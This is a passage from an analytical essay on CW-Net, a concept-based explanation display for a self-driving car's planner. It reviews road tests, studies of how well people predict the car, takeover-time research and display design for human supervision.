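After noticing this, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that the caution was justified, because the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and a rule-based backup system had applied the brakes. According to MIT News, the planner's path would have led to a collision, and the emergency braking began when the car got too close.

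Accounts differ on how much of the problem the display revealed. MIT News says that CW-Net's explanations revealed that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. The preprint attributes that finding to the later analysis, and The Rundown AI also says that the explanation prompted caution before investigators had established the full cause. The preprint's account fits better with what the screen could show. A reading below 1% is a reason to doubt that the planner is responding to a cyclist, but it does not show which inputs the planner receives or which system is braking.

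The same low reading could have appeared if the classifier had failed to recognise cyclists. In the parallel version, the planner might still have been handling them well. That is less likely in the serial version, because the planner's final choice depends on the concepts, though information about a cyclist could still leak through the other concepts. How much a driver should infer from a low number therefore depends partly on how accurately CW-Net recognises cyclists.

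The planner's missing input also explains the low reading in this case. If the planner's internal numbers contained nothing about cyclists, the classifier could not have used them to recognise one, and the reading would probably have been just as low on an empty road. The reading became informative when the driver compared it with the cyclist in front of the car.

Other displays could also have exposed the fault. A screen showing the path chosen by the planner, rather than the final path after any safety system had changed it, would have shown the line continuing towards the cyclist as the car braked. A light indicating that the backup system was braking would have been simpler. Either could have shown the driver that the planner had not chosen to stop, but only the concept reading indicated that the planner's problem was with cyclists, and it did so before anyone had examined the logs.

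The analysis of the cyclist stop is the firmest of the three because engineers can check whthe planner has an input for cyclists, and can compare its chosen path with the braking command to see which system stopped the car. Kenny and colleagues do not identify the backup as Lab2Car, but the fault is the same kind that Heim and colleagues found with Urban Driver. In both cases, the planner chose an unsafe path and another part of the software kept the car from following it.

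### A warning, or a hypothesis to test?

In the cone case, the display helped after the event, whereas an alarm has to change what the driver does during it. Its reading gave the team an alternative to the driver's explanation, and they tested that alternative by removing the cone and driving again. Rearranging the scene would likewise be the way to settle the question about the parked cars.

In the cyclist case, the reading worked more like an alarm, because the driver acted on it before anyone knew the cause. The backup was already braking, and the car would have stopped whether or not the driver looked at the screen. But the reading changed how much the driver relied on the car around the cyclist from then on.

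The reading was also easy to miss. An alarm usually adds a light or a sound, but here the sign of trouble was a number that stayed low. To notice it, a driver has to know that "close to cyclist" is on the list, expect it to be high, and check. The Rundown AI reports that, according to the developers' project page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. Software could do part of the comparison and warn the driver when the car has detected a nearby cyclist but the "close to cyclist" probability stays low, so the driver wouldn't have to find the disagreement in a column of percentages.

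Mistakes would also have different consequences in the two cases. A driver who slows down because of a misleadingly low cyclist reading loses a few seconds, whereas one who wrongly dismisses "approaching stopped vehicle" as a phantom and accelerates could cause a crash. On a closed course the crew could look around and repeat the run, but a driver in traffic may have to decide before they can do either.

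Kenny told MIT News that real-time data "lets you test the system during deployment", where people would otherwise wonder why the car had stopped. The team did this in the road tests, but they had a car that repeated its mistakes, a place where they could safely change the scene, and engineers who could examine the software afterwards. Most drivers have none of these. Someone who commutes past the same spot every day might get to observe repeated runs, and could learn that the car brakes there with or without a cone, but they couldn't check whether the planner or a backup system was applying the brakes.

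## Do people predict the vehicle better when they see its concepts?

Kenny and colleagues followed the road tests with an online study of 120 participants, who judged why the car had stopped. The team has since reported two more online studies, in which people predicted what the car would do. Prediction is closer to an operator's job, but the published accounts describe these two studies in much less detail.

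### Rejecting a mistaken belief

The 120 recruits watched videos of the three road cases, in which the car stopped near a pickup zone, a traffic cone and a cyclist. They read either an explanation based on the car's concepts or a sentence with no information about the event. They then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief, such as that the cone had caused the stop.

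Average agreement with the mistaken belief was 3.37 among people who read the concept explanation and 5.46 among people who read the generic sentence. The difference was 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. If the ratings in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random reader of the concept explanation would agree less with the belief than a random reader of the generic sentence about 87% of the time.

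Still, 3.37 is not far below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. Most people may have become unsure about the mistaken belief, or some may have firmly rejected it while others kept it. Either could produce this average, but an operator who has rejected a belief will act differently from one who is unsure.

Someone can also reject a wrong belief about the car and still mispredict what it will do. In the cone case, rejecting the belief should improve the prediction, because anyone who stops blaming the cone should expect the car to stop there without it. But in the cyclist case, a better understanding could make the prediction worse. The car consistently stopped for the cyclist, so a participant who wrongly credited the planner would correctly expect it to stop again. Someone who learned that the planner had ignored the cyclist, but didn't know about the backup brakes, would have good reason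 to be careful but might wrongly expect a collision.

The generic sentence was also a weak comparison. It left people with only the video, and in the road cases the obvious cause was supposed to be wrong. Any sentence naming a different cause, even a false one, would probably have lowered agreement. The researchers could have checked this by giving a third group a plausible concept that the planner had not activated. If agreement had fallen as far in that group, the effect would have come from people's willingness to believe whatever explanation they were given.

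People tend to believe explanations. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of visual explanation for image classifiers on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations led people to trust the classifiers' answers, even wrong ones, and did not help them tell which answers were right. The study did not test driving displays, but its result is a reason to test concept displays with false readings as well as true ones.

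The study also treated the driver's belief as wrong in all three videos, so a participant who had become suspicious of every obvious cause would have scored as well as one who understood the concepts. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need videos in which the obvious cause was the real one. In the pickup-zone video, participants who kept blaming the zone may have been right, because the road test never established that parked cars had caused the stop.

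Recruiting more people would not have solved these problems, because there would still have been only three stops. The psychologist Herbert Clark described this limitation in 1973 for language experiments that tested many people on a few words. Such experiments can show how people in general respond to those words, but reveal much less about how they respond to other words. Similarly, the results from the 120 recruits are good evidence that people can learn the intended lesson from these three explanations, but weak evidence about other unexpected stops.

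### Predicting what the car will do

MIT News reports that the larger online studies used driving situations recorded on the roads of Las Vegas. Its article doesn't give participant numbers, but The Rundown AI does. One study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other, on situation awareness, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and the researchers analysed data from 99 participants after attention checks.

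People predicted the vehicle's behaviour better when they saw the concepts, and The Rundown AI adds that in the 99-person study this included surprising events. That is the CW-Net result most relevant to operators, who seldom need help predicting routine driving. Neither The Rundown AI nor MIT News gives the size of the improvement. MIT News calls it significant, which in statistics means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but a significant improvement can still be too small to matter on the road.

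Speed and steering are a much fairer comparison than a generic sentence because they show what the car is doing. A participant who sees the speed falling and the wheel turning left can already make a reasonable guess about the next few seconds, so the concepts had to add something to that guess.

The concepts may have helped partly by showing participants the answer. CW-Net calculates its activations separately for each candidate path, so a reading for the chosen path describes what the car is about to do as well as the scene around it. If the screen shows "left" at 95% while the car is still going straight, a participant can predict a left turn by reading the label, without knowing how the planner decides. The speedometer and steering angle describe only the present, so they can't reveal the upcoming turn this way.

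A line on the screen showing the intended path would help an operator predict what the vehicle will do, and more precisely than concepts would. To show that concepts are worth adding, researchers would have to compare a screen that has both the line and the concepts with one that has only the line. The most informative moments would be those when the line still looks normal but a concept reading is already wrong, and there is still time before the planned path becomes dangerous. For example, "close to cyclist" might stay near zero as the car approaches a cyclist.

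If a person drove the car in the public-road recordings, as The Rundown AI reports, predictions could also be scored against either what the human did or what the planner would have done. These are usually the same, but they differ when the planner makes a mistake. For example, the planner might have braked for a vehicle that was not there, while the human drove on. A participant who used the concepts to predict braking would then be marked wrong against the recording, despite predicting the planner correctly. Only a score based on the planner's choice would measure how well people predict the automation.

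Manual recordings also prevent a planner's mistakes from building up. If the planner selects a stop but the human keeps driving, a second later the planner has to select again from further down the road. If it had controlled the car, the car would have slowed, changing its distance to everything around it, and might have got stuck. Participants can learn from a manual recording what the planner selected at each moment, but they don't see where a series of its decisions would have led.

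The study of 39 people included only nine experts, which limits what it can show about expertise. A standard test comparing the average scores of the experts and the 30 non-experts would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were about 1.1 standard deviations or more, which is very large for a behavioural experiment. The study could have been more sensitive to the display's effect if each person made predictions both with and without it, because the researchers could then compare each person's two sets of predictions.

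### What happens when people try to predict other models

Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its output. They have tested whether many kinds of explanation help people do this, mostly with models that classify text, photographs or rows of data. These tasks are slower and simpler than driving, but they make it easier to tell whether people have learned something from an explanation or are merely reading the answer off it.

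Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five types of explanation for models that classified text and tabular data. In one kind of test, they measured how well people predicted the model, let them study examples with explanations, and then tested them again without explanations. In a second kind, people saw a model's decision and predicted how it would change if the input changed slightly.

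Clear improvements were rare. A method called LIME, which estimates how much each feature of the input contributed to a decision, helped with tabular data. Explanations that used representative examples, called prototypes, helped people predict the effects of changes to the input. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

CW-Net's operators would have the display in front of them, so a test without it sets a higher standard than they need to meet. The result still matters if the hope is that drivers will learn the car's habits from the screen, because a driver could use a concept display correctly for months and be no better at predicting the car when busy watching the road. The second kind of test is closer to an operator's problem, such as judging whether a car that stops here for a parked van would also stop if the van were half a metre further from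 the lane.

People can also become better at predicting a model and worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people and a model that estimated New York apartment prices. Some participants saw how the model weighted each feature, and others saw only its estimate. The model used either two features or eight, but its estimates were much the same either way. Participants guessed the model's estimate for an apartment, saw the actual estimate, and then estimated the price themselves.

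Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely than other participants did. When the model was badly wrong about unusual apartments, people who could see its workings were less likely to notice and correct the error. The researchers suggest that information overload may explain this, because participants who were busy with the numbers paid less attention to how unusual the apartment was.

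This is one of the strongest reasons not to treat better prediction as evidence of better supervision. An operator has to compare the car's decision with the road, as these participants had to compare an estimate with the apartment. If concepts draw attention from the road to the planner, the operator may correctly predict a bad decision without recognising that it is bad. Concept displays should arguably do better than a list of price weights, which does nothing to highlight an odd apartment. The cyclist reading on the test track was useful because it contradicted something the driver could see.

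In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) showed 1,150 people the decisions of image classifiers together with heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced the classifier. The participants then predicted the classifier's decisions on new pictures. Heat maps helped when the classifier had learned a simple bias, such as using the background to tell huskies from wolves. They also helped people learn an unfamiliar way to tell leaves apart. None of the heat maps helped when the task was to understand a classifier's failures on a pair of similar categories.

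A heat map shows where an influence came from but doesn't name it. Concepts do name it, so they might succeed where heat maps failed, and the reported improvement on surprising events is encouraging. But a concept already on the list describes a simple bias better than it describes a confusing mixture of small cues. An operator can easily remember that the planner registers a stopped vehicle at a particular spot, but would find it much harder to learn that it does so only when a barrier, a bend and low sun occur together.

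### How many concepts can a person use?

A longer list of concepts can describe the planner more completely, but the operator has more to read and more relationships to learn. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied this trade-off in explanations of how image classifiers recognise scenes. Some existing methods used hundreds or even thousands of concepts, but in tests with people, explanations became much less useful beyond 32.

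CW-Net's lists of eight and ten concepts are well below this limit, but the limit comes from people studying still photographs at their own pace. Those people also had to find the concepts in the picture themselves, which becomes tedious as the list grows, whereas CW-Net finds them for the operator. But the operator has to follow readings that all change as the car moves, so even ten may be too many.

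Memory limits how many displayed concepts an operator can track. Nelson Cowan concluded in his 2001 review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, that people can hold about four separate items in mind at once. Operators can reread a list on the screen, but to notice a change they have to remember the earlier reading, and to notice that something is missing they have to remember what they expected.

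Even if each concept could only be high or low, adding one would double the number of possible screens, and ten concepts would give 1,024. Nobody can learn what the car does after each one, so operators will look for short rules such as "the car brakes when the stopped-vehicle reading rises". A rule like this works if the concept has much the same effect everywhere, but fails if the effect depends on two or three other concepts, as it can in CW-Net's final scoring layer.

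A display could show fewer concepts by leaving out the ones that seldom change or by showing only the highest readings. Showing only the highest readings would be a mistake for operators, because the informative reading in the cyclist case was below 1% and a screen limited to the top three would have hidden it. If the software instead chose concepts based on what the perception system had detected, "close to cyclist" would stay on the screen whenever a cyclist was nearby. The operator would then have two or three relevant numbers to check instead of ten.

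### Novices and experts

A display that helps a beginner can hinder an expert. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had people work with an automated teammate in the video game *Minecraft*. Explanations of the teammate's decisions improved participants' situation awareness. In a second experiment, which measured team performance, novices benefited from the added awareness, though the effort of processing the explanations also hindered them. Experts performed worse with the explanations than without them, apparently because they could not spare the attention.

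The experts in that experiment were good at the task, whereas Motional's experts presumably knew a lot about automated vehicles and perhaps about this planner. These kinds of expertise could have opposite effects. Someone who drives well but has never studied a planner can predict what a sensible driver would do, and may be more surprised than others when the car does something else. An engineer who knows that the planner has no cyclist input can predict the fault without a display, and one who doesn't know is still more likely than a novice to interpret a reading near zero correctly.

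The benefit could therefore be greatest for people in the middle, such as newly trained safety drivers, who understand what the concepts mean but have not yet learned the planner's faults. An improvement averaged over nine experts and 30 non-experts could hide such a pattern. Online non-experts are also poor stand-ins for safety drivers, because they have no training but, with no steering wheel to hold, can give the screen their full attention. MIT News says that the larger study with non-experts gave results similar to those of the road tests. This agreement is welcome, but the tests had such different participants and measures that they could agree for different reasons.

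Experience with the display matters as well as experience with cars. In an online study lasting a few minutes, most people are still learning what "close" means when they make their first predictions. Practice could make them faster and more accurate, but it could also lead them to ignore readings that have been unremarkable for weeks. A short study would miss both changes.

### Why failures are harder to predict than ordinary driving

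People start with a good model of ordinary driving because they know how people drive. Someone who has never heard of a planner will correctly predict that a car stops at a red light and slows for a bend. This model works only while the planner does what a careful human would do, so it fails when the planner makes a mistake.

It also makes average accuracy misleading. Suppose three people each make 1,000 predictions about a car that behaves normally in 980 cases and surprisingly in 20. Person A always expects normal behaviour. Persons B and C use a display to predict half of the surprises, but they also expect surprises that do not happen, B in 15 cases and C in five. The numbers in the table are invented.

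| Person | Normal cases predicted correctly | Surprises predicted correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always expects normal behaviour | 980 of 980 | 0 of 20 | 98.0% |
| B, uses the display with 15 false alarms | 965 of 980 | 10 of 20 | 97.5% |
| C, uses the display with 5 false alarms | 975 of 980 | 10 of 20 | 98.5% |

B scores lower overall than A, even though A is useless as a supervisor, and C scores only half a percentage point higher than A. A study that reported only overall accuracy could therefore miss the entire benefit of the display, so it matters that the 99-person study analyzed surprising events separately.

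Because surprises are rare, researchers often select extra clips that contain them. With equal numbers of normal and surprising clips, A would be right 50% of the time, B about 74% and C about 75%. The display then looks very useful, but B and C look almost equally accurate. On a real drive they differ greatly. When B expects a surprise, one occurs only 40% of the time, compared with 67% for C. An operator who intervened whenever B expected a surprise would interrupt normal driving more often than they would correct a mistake.

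Experience helps little with rare failures. A car that mishandled 3% of cyclists would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 without a problem. After those 100 encounters, most drivers would be confident that the car was safe around cyclists. A concept display could help them learn faster, because they could see a near-zero reading for "cyclist" at every encounter, including those that end well. This works only for faults that affect a displayed concept.

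Predicting where the next failure will happen is even harder, because an operator has to know what triggers the error. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net does not show this. It can show that the car is stopping because the scene resembles training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but not why the network treats them as similar.

They suggest combining concepts with the examples used in their earlier prototype wrapper. A screen could then show the concept and the training scene that most resembles the present one. An engineer who saw the same picture of a van beside a concrete barrier after several phantom stops might suspect the barrier and look for other places that had one. Hase and Bansal found that prototypes helped people predict how a decision would change with the input, which gives the idea some support, but they did not test prototypes on a moving scene. A driver would have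 little chance to study a picture while the car was braking, so the examples would be more useful to an engineer after the drive.

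## Can an operator read an explanation and act on it in time?

At 50 km/h a car covers about 28 metres during a two-second glance at a screen. Unlike the participants in the online studies, a driver has to read the concepts while the car is moving, and the time spent reading reduces the time left to act.

### From a glance to the brake pedal

To act on a display, an operator has to notice that something on it matters, read it, compare it with the road, decide whether to intervene, and move a hand or foot. These steps can overlap, and a driver who already suspects a problem may complete them faster. The table gives invented times for a driver whose car is not responding to a cyclist ahead.

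| Step | Concept percentages on a central screen | Planned path drawn over the road |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the display | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Read it | 2.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Compare it with the road | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Decide | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Act | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 4.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Distance covered at 50 km/h | 63 m | 35 m |

Suppose the cyclist comes into view 60 metres away. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 46 metres, or 3.3 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes take effect. The driver who sees a path has 0.8 seconds to spare, and the one who reads percentages is 1.2 seconds too late. At 30 km/h the car needs only 5 metres to stop, so the driver has 6.6 seconds and either display is fast enough. A concept display that is fast enough on a slow test track may therefore be too slow on an ordinary city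 street.

The two seconds for reading apply only if the driver knows which line to look at. CW-Net's ten-concept list contains about 19 words and ten percentages. Adults read ordinary prose at roughly four words a second, so the whole list would take about seven seconds, in which time the vehicle would travel about 100 metres. The US road safety regulator's 2013 distraction guidelines treat two seconds as the limit for a single glance away from the road. A driver who kept to that limit would need four glances to read the list, and the first percentages could be out of date by the last glance.

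A driver can also ignore the screen and watch whether the car slows for the cyclist. In an emergency, the display is useful only if it reveals the fault before the car's movement does. A low "close to cyclist" reading could do this, because it may be visible before the car should start braking.

Phantom braking leaves even less time. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared from 50 km/h stops in 3.5 seconds, so a driver who needs 4.5 seconds to read an explanation and react would respond only after the car had stopped. The explanation could still help the driver decide whether to move off again, but they would read it too late to prevent a rear-end collision.

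### How long a takeover takes

Most research on takeovers concerns cars that issue a takeover request, usually a sound, a light or a vibration. Researchers time the driver's response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. In the review, response time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers generally take to be a turn of the wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%.

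An analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 38 metres. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers of real test vehicles took over faster. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall figure of 1.14 seconds. Test drivers are trained to expect trouble and may keep their hands close to the wheel, which could explain much of the difference.

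Traffic, urgency and what else drivers are doing all affect how long they take. In one experiment in the review, young drivers who were not on the phone took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. In another, where people were reading and the situation was not urgent, younger drivers took 3.61 seconds and older ones 4.33. Age made no significant difference in the first experiment, so a designer can't simply add a fixed allowance for older drivers.

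The average takeover time is also a poor guide to how much warning drivers need, because a minority take much longer than the rest. Giving everyone more warning helps only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early takeover request as a false alarm and ignore it. They could also come to ignore a display that drew attention to every doubtful concept reading far in advance.

In a silent failure, the car gives no warning, so the driver has to notice the problem before responding. *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025) compared two groups in partly automated driving. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and drivers with their hands off it after 8.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 51 and 118 metres in those times. Every hands-on driver responded before the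 vehicle drifted across the lane boundary.

### Six failures without a warning

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether displays help with silent failures. Their 48 drivers, aged 23 to 42, sat in a moving simulator and supervised a partly automated car. An augmented-reality head-up display, which overlays graphics on the driver's view of the road, showed each group of 12 something different:

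- One group saw no added graphics.
- One saw coloured boxes and labels around the objects the car had detected.
- One saw a green line for the path the car planned over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its safety margin.
- One saw both the boxes and the path.

Half the drivers in each group drove by day and half by night. Each driver faced six failures on a loop through a simulated city. Three hazards were in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. The other three were hidden at first, including a pedestrian behind an advertising board. Drivers could see each hazard, or a clue to it, for 8 to 15 seconds. The only sign of trouble on the displays was a missing box or a planned path that ran into the hazard.

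Drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded trials, or about 85%. Six failures for each of 48 drivers would have made 288 trials, 70 more than were recorded. When drivers took over, they had an average of 1.1 seconds left. A car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres in that time, barely more than the distance covered by the hard stop in the example above.

The displays made no statistically significant difference to whether drivers took over, and none directly gave drivers significantly more time. Conditions on the road had much larger effects. Drivers had about 1.1 seconds more to spare when the hazard was visible from the start, and 0.6 seconds less at night.

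Wang and colleagues then looked for an indirect effect, in which a display raises situation awareness and awareness makes a takeover more likely. They found one for all three displays and concluded that designers should concentrate on helping drivers understand the scene. But a display's total effect also includes its direct effect, and adding the two estimates gives 0.44 for the boxes, 0.19 for boxes and path together, and about zero for the path alone. (These are units of the statistical model, not percentages.) The path seemed to help through awareness, but a negative direct estimate cancelled the gain. That direct estimate is too uncertain to show that the path did harm, but the experiment provides no evidence that the path increased takeovers overall.

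Drivers rated their own awareness in a questionnaire after each failure. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian may well give a higher rating than one who has just hit a pedestrian, so the outcome of the takeover could have produced the ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence the ratings. They also report lower awareness at night in their results, but in their discussion they try to explain why it was higher.

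The lack of a direct effect is also weak evidence, because each group was small. The researchers calculated that the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. A larger experiment might find that the boxes increase takeovers.

Several features of the experiment probably made failures easier to catch than they would be on a road. Everyone had practised on one failure beforehand and could expect another every few minutes. The simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees or pressed the brake by 10%, so a takeover counted as a success even if the driver would then have crashed. The researchers classed takeovers at other times as errors, but their performance analysis covers only success and lead time. An operator who takes the wheel whenever a box flickers would catch many failures but also interrupt a lot of good driving, which this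 analysis would miss.

Wang and colleagues left out the confidence percentages that the software could have printed beside each box, to avoid overloading the drivers. They did not use a workload questionnaire, so the study doesn't show how much effort even the simpler graphics took. But drivers who saw both the boxes and the path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower, on a scale that went up to 7, than drivers who saw only the boxes, and the researchers suspect clutter. This is directly relevant to concept displays because CW-Net's screen showed detected objects, a path and a column of percentages.

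### Showing where the car intends to go

Other experiments have found more benefit in displaying the planned path. *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield* (Jung, Labriola and Baek, 2023) tested a path projected on the windscreen during silent failures. (At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly.) Wang and colleagues say that the projected path improved takeover responses, although the path group in their own experiment showed no such improvement.

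In a separate simulator experiment, drivers with their hands off the wheel watched a car drive itself on an urban expressway for about 20 minutes, until it failed to detect an object in its way. For 21 drivers, a head-up display continuously marked where the car would be in one, two and three seconds. For another 23, an arrow appeared only when the planned path changed. With the continuous markers, 19 of 21 drivers avoided the object, compared with 13 of 23 with the arrow. Drivers with the markers also took hold of the wheel earlier (4.0 seconds before the expected collision, compared with 2.2) and overrode the steering earlier (3.1 seconds before, compared with 2.0).

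The display showed neither group an avoiding manoeuvre, but drivers seem to have noticed this much sooner from markers that kept pointing straight ahead than from the absence of an arrow. The experiment had no group without a display, so it shows the advantage of one design over the other, not the full benefit of showing a path. The gain of one to two seconds was also smaller than the 4.8-second difference between hands-on and hands-off drivers in Hussain and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments staged different failures, but whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel may matter at least as much as what the display shows.

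Even a path takes time to interpret. In an online experiment, 394 drivers in Australia looked at photographs of traffic with the car's planned path drawn on the road, coloured red if the car was going to brake and green if it was going to keep going. They judged correctly whether a person needed to intervene 87% of the time. When the path led into danger, they took 4.8 seconds on average, including the time to move a cursor and click, and made more mistakes than when the path was safe. They were new to the display and under no threat of a crash, so a practised driver should be faster. But 4.8 seconds is more than nine times the half second allotted in the table above for reading a path.

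Boxes around detected objects did not change the answers in that experiment, but the boxes were the same in the safe and dangerous photographs, so they could not help people tell the two apart. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, the box was missing when the car had failed to detect the hazard.

In *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2022), 52 drivers each experienced a malfunction in the car's speed control and another in its steering during a simulated city drive. Those with the augmented-reality display took over significantly sooner and crashed less often than those with a basic display. Among drivers who avoided a crash, the quality of the takeover was the same with both displays. Drivers with the augmented-reality display did not report a higher workload, and they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the instruments. But many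 drivers in both groups crashed, and the researchers conclude that partly automated cars in cities need a technical fallback for when the driver does not react in time.

### Speaking, and choosing the moment

Spoken explanations let drivers keep their eyes on the road. Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested them in *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), using a simulated car that could brake by itself. Before it braked, drivers heard how the car was about to act ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both messages, or neither. Drivers who heard only the "how" message drove poorly, and those who heard only the "why" message drove better. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. Drivers preferred the "why" message alone, so a developer who followed their preference would have chosen a less safe option.

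Concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" are "why" messages, so this result is encouraging for concept displays. But the obstacles in Koo's simulator were actually present in the simulation. A driver who hears "stopped vehicle ahead" on an empty road has to check whether there is one, and looking for it could delay them.

Sound can also speed up the response to an ordinary alert. Liang and colleagues cite another experiment in which drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual request and 2.11 seconds to respond to one that combined an image with a sound. *Designing An Informative Interface for Transfer of Control* compares three dashboards in a study of 42 drivers of partly automated cars. Combined visual and audio feedback helped the drivers stay aware of the situation, and information about the shape of the road could also improve how they took back control.

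Listening still takes up attention. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured how drivers steered after lane-keeping failures that varied in how quickly they would have taken the car off the road. Drivers took over more slowly when they also had to listen for target letters in a stream of sounds, although they rarely let the car leave the road. An operator listening to a running commentary on ten concepts would have a similar task. Reading out only the concept that matters would take a second or two, but the software would first have to identify it.

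The display would also have to show explanations at the right time. In *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Gwangbin Kim and colleagues tested timing on real roads with passengers who wore mixed-reality headsets. The headsets showed what the car perceived, what it was attending to, or both, either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing the car's perception improved passengers' ratings of safety, trust and situation awareness without adding mental load, even though it gave no reason for the car's actions. The researchers suggest using estimated risk to decide when to show an explanation, especially when passengers have too much to take in.

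Under that rule, if the car estimates the risk and has failed to detect the cyclist, its estimate will probably be low, and the explanation will stay hidden when the operator most needs it.

*When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) studied the timing of speech with 41 passengers in a virtual-reality car. In one condition, the car's voice commented immediately on every event. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. The researchers fixed these choices in advance. Passengers found the selective voice more appropriate and much less of an interruption, but did not trust it more.

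The passengers never had to take over, so the experiment has no takeover results. At 50 km/h, a vehicle would travel 278 metres during a 20-second delay. The selective voice carries a different risk, because it could leave an event unexplained when passengers could already see what was happening. Motional's safety driver could see the cyclist and the car stopping for them, but had still drawn the wrong conclusion about the planner. With a similar rule, an operator in that position might get no explanation.

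### From boxes and paths to percentages

The evidence on takeover times applies to any display, because people need time to move their hands and judge a busy road whatever is on the screen. Evidence on particular graphics is harder to apply to other kinds of display. Drivers can take in a box or path drawn over the road and the hazard itself in the same glance, but a driver who reads "close to cyclist 1%" on a central screen has to look away from the road, find the line, look back and work out that the number should be higher.

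The missing box in Wang and colleagues' experiment is the closest thing to a low concept reading, because in both cases the driver has to notice that something expected is absent. But the gap left by the missing box is right beside the pedestrian, whereas a reading of 1% looks the same whether or not a cyclist is nearby. The higher awareness in the group with boxes is therefore a reason to test concepts on the windscreen, but not evidence that a column of percentages would have the same effect.

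Moving CW-Net's concepts onto the windscreen would not be straightforward. Software can draw a box around an object because the perception system locates it, but CW-Net calculates its concepts for a whole candidate path. With two cyclists ahead, a high value for "close to cyclist" would not show which one the planner was responding to, so a label on either could mislead the driver.

An icon that lights up above 50% would be faster to read than a percentage, but it would look the same at 51% and 99% and would flicker whenever the reading hovered around 50%. Developers could reduce the flicker by lighting the icon only after the reading had stayed above 50% for half a second, but a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time.

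Kenny and colleagues argue that showing concepts in real time makes driving safer by letting drivers anticipate the vehicle's mistakes. This is plausible for a driver who learns over several encounters that the planner is unreliable around cyclists, as the safety driver on Motional's course began to. Such a driver can learn this before a dangerous moment and doesn't need to read the screen during it. The argument is much less plausible for someone who has three seconds to find and interpret an unfamiliar reading.

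### What an engineer can do with more time

A test engineer can pause the recording and spend ten minutes on a stop that lasted four seconds, while the driver had only those four seconds and also had to watch the road. Kenny and colleagues expect the explanations to help test engineers give more precise feedback to the people who improve the planner. Instead of "It braked for no reason near the barrier", an engineer could write "The stopped-vehicle concept rose two seconds before the car braked near the barrier".

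Reviewing a drive afterwards requires more data than the ten percentages on the screen. CW-Net calculates 1,460 activations for each decision, one for each of ten concepts on each of 146 candidate paths. An engineer can compare the chosen path with the rejected ones, plot the readings over the whole approach, and search other drives for the same pattern. These checks would help even if the display had been useless to the driver at the time.

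The safety driver could press a button whenever something seemed wrong, and the software could save the seconds before and after each press so that the right moments are easy to find. A driver in a customer's car can only glance at the display, so it should have very little to read.

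## Can operators correct the vehicle through its concepts?

A driver who sees "close to cyclist" at 1% with a cyclist in front of the car can brake, but might also want to correct the concept. No published account of CW-Net's road tests describes anyone correcting a concept. The team read the concepts on the screen and used other means to change what happened next.

People can correct an automated vehicle in four ways:

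- take control by steering or braking
- change when and where they use the automation, for instance by switching it off before a street full of cyclists
- tell the vehicle that it has misread the scene, and let it choose a path again
- repair the software after the drive, if they are engineers

A display that helps with one kind of correction may be useless for another. To take control, a driver needs to know in time that the car is about to do something wrong, but not why. Someone deciding where to use the automation has longer to think and can be wrong about the cause. For example, if the car brakes for no reason near a traffic cone, a driver who switches off the automation there will avoid the stop whether or not the cone triggers it. Telling the vehicle that it has misread the scene works only if the misreading caused the mistake and the planner responds sensibly to the right information.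 To repair the software, engineers have to find the part at fault.

In the road tests, the safety driver changed how they used the automation by being more cautious around the cyclist, and the readings gave engineers ideas about what to repair.

### Changing a concept by hand

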